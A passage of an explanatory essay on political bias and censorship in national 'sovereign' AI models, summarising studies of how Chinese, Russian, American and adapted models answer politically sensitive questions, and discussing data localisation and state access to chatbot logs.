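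Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated parts of the study with current models and reports that the main findings hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine models, in both English and Chinese. Neither study shows that anyone planned these results, and Fortune (2026) notes the lack of evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

State media can also influence a model's answers after training, when the model searches the web, so carefully cleaning the training corpus wouldn't solve the problem. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, researchers gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers shifted toward the claims of the country whose articles the models were given, and the shift was largest when the articles were written in English for foreign readers.

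However, a local language or a national label doesn't reliably predict a model's politics. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had adapted from it. The researchers asked each model how likely the factual side was to be right, rather than the Kremlin's, on ten subjects. In detailed Russian prompts, Saiga, adapted for Russian speakers, gave the factual side an average of 78%, compared with 70% for Gemma and 50.5% for Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian speakers. The researchers suspect that Saiga's training data contained more material rebutting the Kremlin's claims, though they didn't examine the data.

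Wording also had a large effect. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians have a distinct national identity, Gemma gave the factual side 35% in response to a detailed prompt and 75% in response to a casual one.

A law requiring developers to train only on domestic text would therefore probably change a model's political answers most in countries where the state controls much of that text. Ordinary restrictions on exporting data don't have that effect.

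### The lack of comparable Saudi and Indian evidence

Noels, Pan, Liu and their colleagues tested no Saudi or Indian models, so their results can't show how Humain's assistant or Sarvam's models handle politics. The 37-country comparison included India but tested American models. It left out Saudi Arabia, presumably because people speak Arabic in many countries.

*136 Countries* gives some reason to expect state influence in Arabic. In its audit, 83% of the Arabic state-media pages came from outlets under government control. But several rival governments run Arabic outlets, so a Saudi model might absorb Qatari views along with Saudi ones. As with harmful requests, the best test would be to compare Humain's newest model with the MiniMax model it was built on, using questions about Saudi and Chinese politics. Filtering on Chinese subjects would suggest that Humain's model inherited the limit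 from MiniMax's. Refusals about the Saudi royal family that MiniMax's model doesn't make would suggest that the limit was added locally.

### Censorship or protection from foreign bias?

Critics see "sovereign" AI as a new form of censorship. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an advocacy article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, argues that Russia's AI law turns models into tools of state propaganda. The Russian and Chinese governments say their rules defend law, national values and social stability, and Vladimir Putin worries about models trained on "foreign values".

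Governments are right that American models aren't neutral. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024) found that a model's answers to survey questions were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Noels and colleagues cite research in which a large Llama 3 model leaned toward progressive views. They also found that Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused questions most often when they were about people from the United States and other developed countries. American companies can also deliberately change a chatbot's politics. xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic.

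Overall refusal rates can make American models look more restrictive than Chinese ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests on social issues, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But the two models refused different subjects, and DeepSeek's most common refusals concerned topics such as the persecution of intellectuals in China.

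AI companies have begun to measure the political balance of their models, but they usually run the tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, reports a score of 94% for even-handedness on its own test.

The critics have the stronger case when a model denies documented events or hides them from the people they affect. Local culture can justify different advice about weddings or a different tone about religion, but not a claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Who imposes the restriction and whether users can choose another model also matter. An American who dislikes ChatGPT's politics can switch to Grok or download Qwen, while China blocks ChatGPT and requires its own public chatbots to pass political tests.

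Noels and colleagues recommend a wider range of regional models and more openness about moderation. More models would help only if people could choose among them. Russia's plan to reserve some fields for approved models would limit that choice, even if each approved model reflected a real local viewpoint.

A country may be able to have its perspective represented without building its own model or suppressing other views. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) includes a test in which models answered as a "Chinese patriot". In the Russian-language version, Llama 4 favored China over Britain in 89.5% of cases. A chatbot could openly let users choose a national perspective.

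### Local servers and users' logs

Local hosting can make political control easier even if it doesn't change the model, because officials can threaten the company's local staff as well as its servers. A government has less power over a provider with no local office, although it can still block the website.

Local storage can also make it easier for police to obtain records of what people ask chatbots. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data, and the keys needed to read it, to China. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese authorities would no longer need to go through American courts to get it. Chatbot logs could be even more revealing, because people ask about their illnesses, employers and political doubts.

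A storage rule doesn't by itself give officials the right to read the data, but other laws often do. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies. India's Information Technology Act lets the government order companies to decrypt information. A 2016 Russian law requires registered messaging services to keep users' messages for up to six months and hand them over to the security services, though it is less clear which chatbots the law covers.

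The audits measured chatbots' answers, not how often officials obtain chat logs. Even rare requests for logs could discourage people from asking sensitive questions. A Moscow teacher who expects the security services to read her chats might not ask Alice about Bucha, even if Alice would answer accurately.

Foreign hosting would reduce that risk but could expose her chats to another government, since American law applies to data held by American providers. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, no provider would have a log to hand over, but the model would still have whatever political slant its developer had trained into it.
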